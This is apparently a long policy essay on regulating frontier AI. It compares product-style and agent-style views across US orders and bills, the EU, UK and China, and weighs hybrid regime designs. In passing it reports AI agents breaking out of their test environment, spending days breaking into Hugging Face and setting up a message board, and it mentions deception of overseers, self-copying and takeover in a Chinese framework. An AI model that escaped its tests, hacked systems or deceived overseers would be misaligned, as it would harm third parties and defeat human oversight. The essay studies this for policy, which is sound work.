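| White House Accord, September 2026 | A technology that should behave as intended | Developers | Training and deploying frontier models | No |
| Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026 | A possible threat to human control | Developers | 10^25 operations; superintelligence | Not law |

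Five of the thirteen measures bind companies today. Whether they apply depends on offering a service for China's two, destination for the chip controls, compute for SB 53, and both compute and intended purpose for the EU Act. This count gives a chip ban the same weight as a rule for chatbots, but it does show that governments have not acted on only one view.

### The United States, from reporting to dominance

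President Biden's order of October 2023 drew on both views. In it, he asked agencies to apply existing law on housing, health and employment to AI, as a product regulator would. He also used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests and how they protected the weights. The order's definition of the models of concern listed three dangers: help with weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". In response to these dangers, the order required only information from developers.

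Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later, he signed an order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (text reproduced by CustomsMobile, a legal reference site). His AI Action Plan followed in July. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* says the plan treats winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative. The plan also recommended research on controlling AI systems and tests of leading models for security risks, but it gave these tasks to government agencies. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, classes the plan as applying mainly to government.

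In December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accused Trump's predecessor of trying to "paralyze this industry" and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House later proposed a national framework, which AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) lists as not yet enacted.

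### A review that nobody has to undergo

The executive order of 2 June 2026 changed direction somewhat. Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but cancelled because he disliked the text. He told reporters he did not want to endanger America's lead over China and everyone else, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

The version he signed, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up this process:

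1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
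4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

The same section of the order says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or permission before release. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House also posted that it was not overseeing AI models. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), Ropes & Gray nonetheless considers the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing the most advanced models before release.

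A trigger based on ability, measured before release, seems to fit the agent view. But the order counts only hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was very good at deceiving its overseers but mediocre at breaking into computers. The rest of the order deals with resilience and crime. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, and to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. It also directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This is close to Project Glasswing with the government as a partner, and Narayanan and Kapoor could support most of it.

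Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Fable 5. Gold reports that when Lutnick lifted them, he said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. The controls do not legally contradict the order, because its disclaimer limits only the order's own section on frontier models. But developers deciding whether to volunteer for review now know that the government can also act without their consent.

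Outsiders can't easily tell how the review works. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order's 30-day tasks were due by 2 July, which puts the 60-day deadline for designing the framework at 1 August. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the president to publish it.

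### The Accord and the Force

By September, the Hugging Face break-in and other escapes had led to calls for stronger measures. Trump rejected new guardrails and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. Then, on 29 September, he and executives from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The Accord calls for four layers of control at each company, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

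Most of the Accord's text treats AI as a product subject to quality control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes passages that make every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely" and for ensuring that the technology "behaves as intended". But under another clause, companies are to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which treats the model itself as the hacker. Because the Accord covers training, it also seems to apply to research models that a company never sells, which the EU's AI Act may not.

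The Accord is also much weaker than any law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. Trump called it morally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Officials and the companies agreed some dates on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to have internal teams and external auditors by the end of 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same January date. The Accord provides no penalty of its own, though the Federal Trade Commission might bring a deception claim against a company that falsely told customers it complied.

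Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The Force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) says the Force has 120 days to examine AI's risks and opportunities, and will look at how the government could better respond to incidents using its existing powers. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high".

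The Justice Department created a task force in November to target foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The listed targets do not include AI systems acting autonomously.

### Ten million dollars for testing

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said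 its staff now had to report informally to a White House office, which critics feared would politicise the results. Others thought this link might bring the centre more money and attention.

The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the results and set standards. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the normal-technology thesis, told the AP that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act. If an agent books a flight, the older tests check only whether it made the right booking and miss any serious mistake it made along the way. This complaint from the product side suggests that the federal government has not acted on the product view either.

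The midterm elections of November 2026 could change this. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote, according to Lau and colleagues. House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. But Democrats disagree about who should be in charge of AI policy, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI committee to protect their own jurisdictions.

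Trump can also veto whatever they pass. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

### Britain studies loss of control but does not legislate

Britain's Conservative government took the product view in its March 2023 white paper on AI, although the paper defined AI by its adaptivity and autonomy, which seems to support the agent view. Under the policy, existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and competition, would apply five principles, including safety and fairness, within their own fields, and Parliament would pass no new AI law for the time being.

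In November 2023 the UK government hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and created an AI Safety Institute to examine the most advanced models. The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the handful of companies building the most powerful models. It won the election, but the new government's update on AI in September 2026 still listed no bill to do so.

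In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. In the announcement it emphasised weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute went on studying loss of control and announced a £15 million fund for alignment research five months later, so the change doesn't quite amount to a move from the agent view to a concern with criminals. British ministers evidently take the agent view seriously enough to pay for research on it, but they have not placed any duty on a company because of it.

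### China regulates what reaches the public

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, earlier than the EU. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal development. Providers are responsible for what their systems produce, which must reflect "core socialist values". Services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

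China's rules on human-like services, in force since July 2026, follow the same pattern. The draft its internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required companion apps to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and a human to take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. Megan Garcia's lawsuit in Florida was about the same danger, but the court would have had to address it after a death.

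These are product rules in form, because they apply to a service and hold its provider responsible for it. But much of their purpose is political, since a chatbot that discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre has no safety defect in the engineering sense.

Chinese official language about loss of control goes much further. A safety framework issued in September 2024 by a national standards committee warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans. Few government documents describe a successor so plainly. Yet the framework is voluntary, and a Chinese laboratory that trained such a system for its own use would fall under the research exemption in the 2023 rules. Chinese regulators have other ways to put pressure on companies, many of them informal, so they may be able to do more than the written law suggests.

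### From Bletchley to the Security Council

The European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, supported the Bletchley Declaration. It acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or from problems aligning AI with what people intend. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep within those limits. This was a voluntary version of the conditional pause that Amodei now wants Congress to require.

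The theme changed in February 2025, when the organisers of the Paris summit called it the AI Action Summit and gave much of it to investment, jobs and sustainability. J.D. Vance, the US vice-president, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The US and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. A year later India held an AI Impact Summit in New Delhi under the headings of people, planet and progress. Some of this shift probably reflects who attended, since governments with no leading AI company of their own may worry more about being left out than about a foreign company losing control of a model.

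The Hugging Face break-in brought the older theme back, this time at the United Nations. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) responded to three days of events in September. On the Monday, a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI. The same declaration appears to have proposed exploring an international oversight body. On the Tuesday, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On the Wednesday, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The Council can impose binding sanctions, but none of these requests would stop a company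 from training a model.

Trump apparently objected to global schemes but not to every agreement. Axios reported that on 25 September, after his summit with Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November. A small precedent came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

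If AI agents from an American test broke into a Chinese power company, American officials could use an incident channel to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. The channel would help whether the agents had aims of their own or had found an unexpected way to cheat on the test. It would not require either country to slow its AI development.

### Three readings

The product view explains only some of what governments have done. It fits China's rules on services, most of the EU's Act, and Britain's reliance on existing regulators. It does not fit the EU's chapter on systemic risk or SB 53, both of which apply because of a model's training compute, whatever anyone uses the model for. Nor does it fit the US federal government, which has declined to regulate AI rather than regulating it as a product. Congress has passed none of the AI liability bills, and Narayanan and Kapoor's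 programme of resilience needs far more than a small testing centre that has stopped publishing.

Another possibility is that governments treat AI as a strategic asset, like oil or shipyards, rather than as a product or an agent. The evidence for this is strong in the US since January 2025. Trump has named dominance as the goal in his orders, an intelligence chief runs the Force, and both the chip controls and the Fable 5 order depend on who receives the technology. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the Force's leadership frames safety as a security matter to be handled with executive discretion and secrecy, which overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The approval of H200 sales to China fits less well, because a government guarding an asset doesn't usually let its main rival buy it, though officials may have hoped to keep Chinese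 companies dependent on American chips.

Treating AI as an asset assumes that its owner controls it. If a successor is possible, the country that builds one first may be the first to lose control of it. Someone who believes that may still want to race, hoping to get there first and be more careful than the others would have been. But no federal law in force requires American companies to take that extra care.

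The last reading is that the incidents of 2026 changed what governments say more than they changed the law. This is clearly true of Washington and the UN so far. An accord, a declaration, a Security Council briefing and a Senate hearing followed the break-in, and ExecutiveGov reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills. By early December, none of this had produced a binding duty. Five months is a short time for lawmaking, though, since the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

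Rhetoric and law had also moved in opposite directions before the incidents. In 2025, while the summits, including the one in Paris, were turning from safety to opportunity, the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply and California passed SB 53. Both refer explicitly to loss of control, in the EU's case through its Code of Practice.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, may show whether Congress will follow. Lau and colleagues report that its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is reworking it to override only weaker state laws and require more reporting of safety incidents. The changes would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, and these would begin inside the laboratory, before there was a product to sell. Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet agreed to the changes.

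## Which policies do both views support?

Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act would regulate AI that helps build AI. The best-known defenders of the product view, and not only people who fear a successor, had already signed a warning about it. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft. At a workshop that July, some of them had spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

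Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence), meaning systems that learn, adapt and coordinate at least as well as top humans and do nearly everything people do, but faster and cheaper. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, it would not be normal at all. Because nobody has solved alignment, both sides think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give today's systems autonomous control of nuclear weapons or data centres. They also think that governments need their own experts, and that improving AI rapidly in secret would be dangerous, perhaps catastrophic.

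The two groups left open whether strong AGI is close. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, and expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace of its development. The groups also disagree about whether people could control superhuman systems without solving alignment. They therefore agree mostly about the next few years, and part of that agreement already looks doubtful. Both groups expected that AI before strong AGI would be unable to work autonomously for long periods, but within eight months OpenAI's AI agents had spent days breaking into Hugging Face.

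### The FRONTIER Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte and Rep. Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July, three days after OpenAI traced that attack to its own tests. The announcement from his office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), includes reasons from both views. Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road", while Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cites an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment.

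The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties increase with the size of the company.

| Developer | Size over the past three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Any | No minimum | Public report on each new model it releases; incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Public safety framework; yearly outside audit; confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
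| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

### Reports on models, including those nobody sells

Both views support developer transparency. Someone with the product view supports it because a hospital choosing a model to draft discharge notes needs to know what the developer tested, and so does a court if the notes turn out to be wrong. Someone who fears that AI could become humanity's successor wants that information before release, while officials can still act on it.

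Models that a company uses only internally have no customers to inform, so the case for reporting on them depends more on the agent view. The FRONTIER Act requires a public report only when a developer makes a model available to others. For internal models, a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether to use them, and must normally send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of catastrophic risks every three months. The attack on Hugging Face came less than two months after the first warning signs at OpenAI, so both could have happened between two summaries.

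This secrecy also falls short of the joint statement, which calls for information about capabilities, safety methods and incidents to reach the public quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor signed that statement too. The confidentiality probably reflects companies' interests more than the product view, as it did in SB 53.

### Incidents in which nobody is hurt

On the product view, incident reports help manufacturers find the same fault in their own products. On the agent view, a harmless escape can matter as much as a harmful one, because it may be the only warning. The difficult question is therefore whether harmless incidents should count. SB 53 counts loss of control only if it kills or injures someone.

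The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report loss of control by itself. A developer has 72 hours to report it after learning enough to reasonably believe it has happened, the same deadline as in SB 1047. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so lawyers could argue about whether something like the message board that OpenAI's agents set up would qualify.

The reports would go to the Commerce Department in confidence, and state attorneys general could request them. Congress would get an anonymised yearly summary, starting by January 2028. The summary might reveal a trend, but it would probably be too vague and too late to help another company find the same hole in its test environment.

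### What an auditor should judge

The product view supports checking that companies keep the promises in their safety frameworks, much as buyers need to know that a CE mark is truthful. But a company can follow a weak framework and still be unsafe, so people who fear an irreversible failure also need someone to judge whether the promises are good enough. The FRONTIER Act provides for both. Large developers would get a yearly compliance audit. Very large ones would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to report at least every six months on whether their precautions are adequate, including for internal models.

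The two views disagree, however, about what "adequate" means. Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can derive such probabilities. Suppose a model is expected to produce $5 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the verifier puts the chance of disaster at 0.1%, the expected harm is $1 billion and the model passes. At 1%, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model fails. The company chooses its verifier, so it has a reason to prefer one that makes low estimates.

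Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this kind of verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite rules. It adds that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed. But revocation would come after the failure, and the bill would let victims of a catastrophe sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This limit fits poorly with the product view, which relies on liability to make people careful, though without some protection few firms might accept the work.

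Industry critics worry more about confidentiality. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection that the audits in an earlier draft could put trade secrets at risk. The introduced bill partly addresses this concern by letting companies restrict what auditors copy or take away.

### Employees and outside researchers

Both views support whistleblower protection, because employees may be the only people who know that a company is hiding a defect or secretly training a dangerous model. Legislators still have to decide which disclosures to protect. If they protect only reports of lawbreaking, they may leave out the most alarming things employees see, because few laws cover internal models. SB 53 addresses this by also protecting reports of serious danger, though it leaves out contractors.

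The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection, although the earlier June draft did. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* says that any member of the public could report an incident through the bill's confidential channel, so employees could too, but "they just can't keep their job afterward". That is slightly overstated, because SB 53 would probably still protect some employees in California. The FRONTIER Act doesn't stop states from protecting whistleblowers.

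Outside researchers risk breaking a developer's terms of use, or even anti-hacking laws, when they test a model for weaknesses. A legal "safe harbour" would protect researchers who follow agreed rules. On the product view, they test AI much as independent testers test cars. On the agent view, they might notice deception that the developer has missed.

But researchers studying an unreleased model need access from the company as well as legal protection, and granting access raises the risk of a leak. Publication is also contentious, because a paper that explains how to get round a safeguard helps criminals as well as engineers. When Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, the government responded with export controls. The FRONTIER Act has no safe harbour for such research.

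### State laws and the November rewrite

The bill as introduced would bar states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws.

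The June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). His objection applies even more strongly to the July bill, because its pre-emption has no end date.

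The bill's pre-emption also covers models that its duties do not. On its face, the bill would stop a state from requiring a catastrophic-risk report from the developer of a small biology model, even though the federal duties would not cover that model. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. As training became more efficient, more dangerous models could fall below the threshold and into this gap.

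The proposal in Trahan's summary of 19 November would replace this with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Someone would still have to decide which laws are more protective, and that would not be obvious if a state required faster incident reports and the federal law required fuller ones. Companies would also lose the single set of rules they wanted. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said the real question is whether there is a "harmonized national approach".

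The rewrite's disclosure and audit rules for AI that helps build AI follow directly from the joint statement's warning about secrecy. Their scope will depend largely on how the bill defines "little human involvement", since AI already does part of the research at leading companies. But Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

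*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. At the start of December the bill was still a proposal, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte. Unless Congress passes the bill before the current term ends in January, Trahan will have to reintroduce it.

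### Sound policy or cheap policy?

Saxena reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said in September that large AI developers and safety advocates both support disclosure and outside audits. Companies may welcome such rules because they cost little to follow, judging by Anthropic's reasons for backing SB 53.

The measures have met serious opposition, however. Fiefia's Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It cleared a committee without dissent, but in February 2026 the White House called it "unfixable", and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). California's legislators dropped outside audits from SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act omits the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft.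 Support seems to weaken when a bill gives people a way to contradict a company. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that even the measures both camps support had produced no concrete federal action.

When people with such different forecasts agree on a policy, that is some evidence the policy is sound, because the case for it doesn't depend on either forecast being right. But the people who signed the joint statement all study AI for a living, and researchers usually want more data. A company that has to pay for an audit may value the results less than they do.

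### Evidence that arrives in time

None of the five measures stops a company from building something dangerous. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to push companies to fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Under the bill, a verifier can recommend corrections, and the company then has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do. The bill doesn't clearly require the company to make the corrections, though later regulations might.

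The bill goes beyond transparency by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use once a catastrophic risk is imminent. A suspension could last up to 45 days at first and could then be extended for renewable periods of 90 days. Each order would have to include the reasons for it, which the letter about Fable 5 did not, and the conditions for ending it.

Defenders of transparency can reply that governments need evidence to choose between the two views. The signatories of the Asterisk statement are working on metrics to show which of their two futures is arriving. Narayanan and Kapoor have also said their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Outsiders can check for this only with companies' help, as METR did at Anthropic.

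This reply is only as good as the timing of the evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a restriction is needed. The restriction costs $100 billion, and failing to impose it when it is needed costs $1 trillion. Restricting at once costs $100 billion. If the government waits, and t is the chance that clear evidence arrives in time, the expected cost in billions is

**0.2 × [t × 100 + (1 − t) × 1,000].**

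If the evidence always arrives in time, waiting costs $20 billion. If it does so half the time, waiting costs $110 billion, which is worse than restricting at once. With these numbers, waiting is better only if t, the chance that the evidence arrives in time, is above about 56%.

Someone with the product view will expect t to be high, because harm grows as people adopt a technology, while someone who fears a successor will expect t to be low, because the first clear evidence could be the disaster itself. Reporting near misses and internal models promptly would raise t on either view.

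## Can one regime combine the two views without contradiction?

A government can require incident reports without deciding whether AI is a product or an autonomous agent. The choice is harder when a company wants to publish a model's weights, because the product view gives the government reasons to welcome the release and the agent view gives it reasons to forbid it. A hybrid regime takes some rules from each view, and whether that is a contradiction depends on how coherent a law needs to be.

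### Three grades of coherence

A set of rules can be coherent in three increasingly demanding ways:

1. People can obey all the rules at once.
2. The rules do not defeat one another's purpose.
3. One rationale justifies them all.

US federal law required generic drug makers to copy the brand-name label, while patients argued that state law required a stronger warning. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the makers could not obey both laws and rejected the patients' claims. The Sanders-Casar moratorium could create a similar conflict, because a court applying product law might find a developer negligent for failing to fix a fault that the moratorium forbade it to fix.

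Two rules can also undermine each other even when it is possible to obey both. Suppose a law licenses only five companies to train powerful models, but also pays them to publish the weights. The companies could comply with both parts, but anyone could soon run the models that the licences were meant to confine. Most laws interfere with each other a little, but combining two rules is a mistake when the combination works less well than one of them would alone.

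Agreeing on a single rationale for the regime is less important. In 1974 Congress limited drivers to 55 miles an hour to save fuel. Road deaths fell, and many people came to support the limit for that reason instead. The limit worked equally well for people who wanted to save fuel and people who wanted safer roads, until fuel became cheap and safety was the only justification left.

A law has to be possible to obey and must not defeat itself, but its supporters can have different reasons for it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted more than this. He thought a state should act on one consistent set of principles, and objected to "checkerboard" compromises, such as banning abortion only for women born in even years. But a hybrid AI law need not be arbitrary in that way. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that prevention is worth more when a harm is difficult to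 reverse. Both sides could accept that principle, but they would still disagree about which harms are difficult to reverse, so it would not settle much.

### Layers by capability

Schonander and MacCarthy propose two "complementary" laws. One would address catastrophic risks from frontier models, along the lines of the Obernolte-Trahan draft. The other, Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke's Algorithmic Accountability Act, would require companies that use AI for important decisions to assess the effects on consumers and try to reduce any harm. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce it.

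If a bank used a frontier model to decide on loans, the model's developer would be responsible under the first law and the bank under the second. Both could comply, much as companies can under the two parts of the EU's AI Act. The laws might still conflict over information, since the bank needs to know how the model behaves while the developer has to protect its secrets from theft. Letting the bank test the model without giving it the weights would resolve most of this conflict.

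Drawing the line between the layers is harder. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* finds that industry and government mostly agree the law should have a separate category for the most advanced systems. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a compute threshold automatically spares smaller developers, because the largest training runs are expensive. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, write that OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, probably used far less than 10^26 operations and still beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. They also ask what a developer should count, such as computing power used to generate training data or on a run that crashed and had to restart.

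### Triggers

A law could instead impose stricter rules only after a dangerous capability appears or an incident occurs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to define frontier models by the capabilities that matter for each risk, and to keep the definition current.

A trigger can appeal politically to both sides because they expect different futures. Someone who expects humans to keep control of AI gives up little by agreeing to harsh rules for models that escape it. People who expect a successor get those rules passed before the emergency, when there is time to hire staff to enforce them.

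Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if dangerous properties trigger stricter rules, developers have an incentive not to test for them. If the stricter rules would cost a company $400 million, and it thinks a test has a one in four chance of triggering them, skipping the test saves it an expected $100 million. A law could remove that incentive by making the test compulsory and treating any untested model as dangerous. The law would still need a reliable test, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

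An incident is easier to recognise than a capability, but it comes later. That delay is tolerable for fraud or faulty medical advice, but not for irreversible harm.

### Developers and uses

The remaining design divides the work by stage, with one set of rules for how companies develop AI and another for how people use it. Leicht wants policy to concentrate on the inputs, meaning the companies that build AI and whoever controls the data, computing power and models. In return, he would stop trying to control most outcomes. He accepts some scams, lost jobs and crimes becoming easier to commit, because he sees no way to prevent these without preventing the whole technological change.

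Ball and Ramakrishnan's version, entity-based regulation, applies to a company based on the company's characteristics rather than those of any one model. Their sample text covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They compare this with banking, where regulators supervise the whole bank because a failure inside it can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A pill, by contrast, doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

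Supervising the whole company would catch dangers that a model-by-model rule misses, such as a spy stealing a training method, an employee sabotaging the security systems, or the company using its own unreleased model to trade on financial markets. It would also prevent an easy way of evading the rule. A developer could train twenty models with 9 × 10^25 operations each and have them work together. No single model would reach the usual threshold of 10^26, even though the developer would have used 1.8 × 10^27 operations in total.

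Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of rules on use. A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, defined important decisions so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm chose who saw the advertisement. But they leave room for laws on particular uses alongside entity-based rules. That makes their proposal a better hybrid than Leicht's, which would leave someone harmed by an ordinary AI product with less protection.

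Spending is an imperfect trigger too. It misses a small company with a dangerous biology model, and anyone who steals a large company's weights. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that rules on inputs worked well while progress came from ever larger training runs, because regulators could track the chips and roughly predict what each run would produce. If progress comes from elsewhere, a company's budget will still show who the leading developers are but will be a weaker guide to what their next model can do. The stage-based design therefore needs a capability trigger for specialised models. With that addition, it is the most promising of the three because its duties mostly fall on different people for different acts, and so rarely conflict.

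### Open weights and few developers

The two views conflict most clearly over open-weight release. Publishing a model's weights helps defenders but makes a recall impossible, so a law can't both allow publication and require the developer to be able to shut down every copy. SB 1047 avoided this contradiction by applying its shutdown requirement only to copies the developer controlled, which left the rest uncovered.

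Delaying publication gives defenders time to patch their software, but it does little about a model that might act against people on its own. A government has to either allow or forbid the open release of such a model. The sensible hybrid allows open release by default but forbids it above some level of danger.

The number of developers creates a similar problem. Having fewer laboratories makes oversight easier and an AI's escape less likely, but Curl and Rozenshtein note that with many developers, one may notice a fault that another missed, and a single failure does less damage. They add that a few giant companies can lobby to weaken the rules meant for them. But many competitors may cut corners on safety to keep up with one another.

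Companies disagree about which of these dangers regulation makes worse. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, accuses the leading companies of shaping the rules to suit themselves. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei says Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow the frontier companies down. A rule that applies only to companies spending at least $1 billion a year spares start-ups the cost of compliance. But it does not stop the largest companies from influencing the regulator, so competition policy is still needed.

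### Approval as a shield

The agent view favours a regulator's approval before release, and the product view relies on lawsuits after harm. The two fit together well unless approval prevents the lawsuits.

In American medical law, FDA approval protects manufacturers from some injury claims but not others. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery. The Supreme Court barred the claims against its maker because the FDA had approved the device through its strictest review. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost her arm after a drug injection keep her award, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label. The results differed because the statutes were worded differently, so Congress could choose either result for AI.

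*Liability for Misuse of Models* describes Dean Ball's proposal for a voluntary system that includes a liability shield. Private bodies licensed by the government would set safety standards, and developers that met them would be protected from lawsuits over what their customers do with a model. The shield would give companies a reason to join, but a victim of misuse might get no compensation, and courts would no longer uncover what the private body overlooked.

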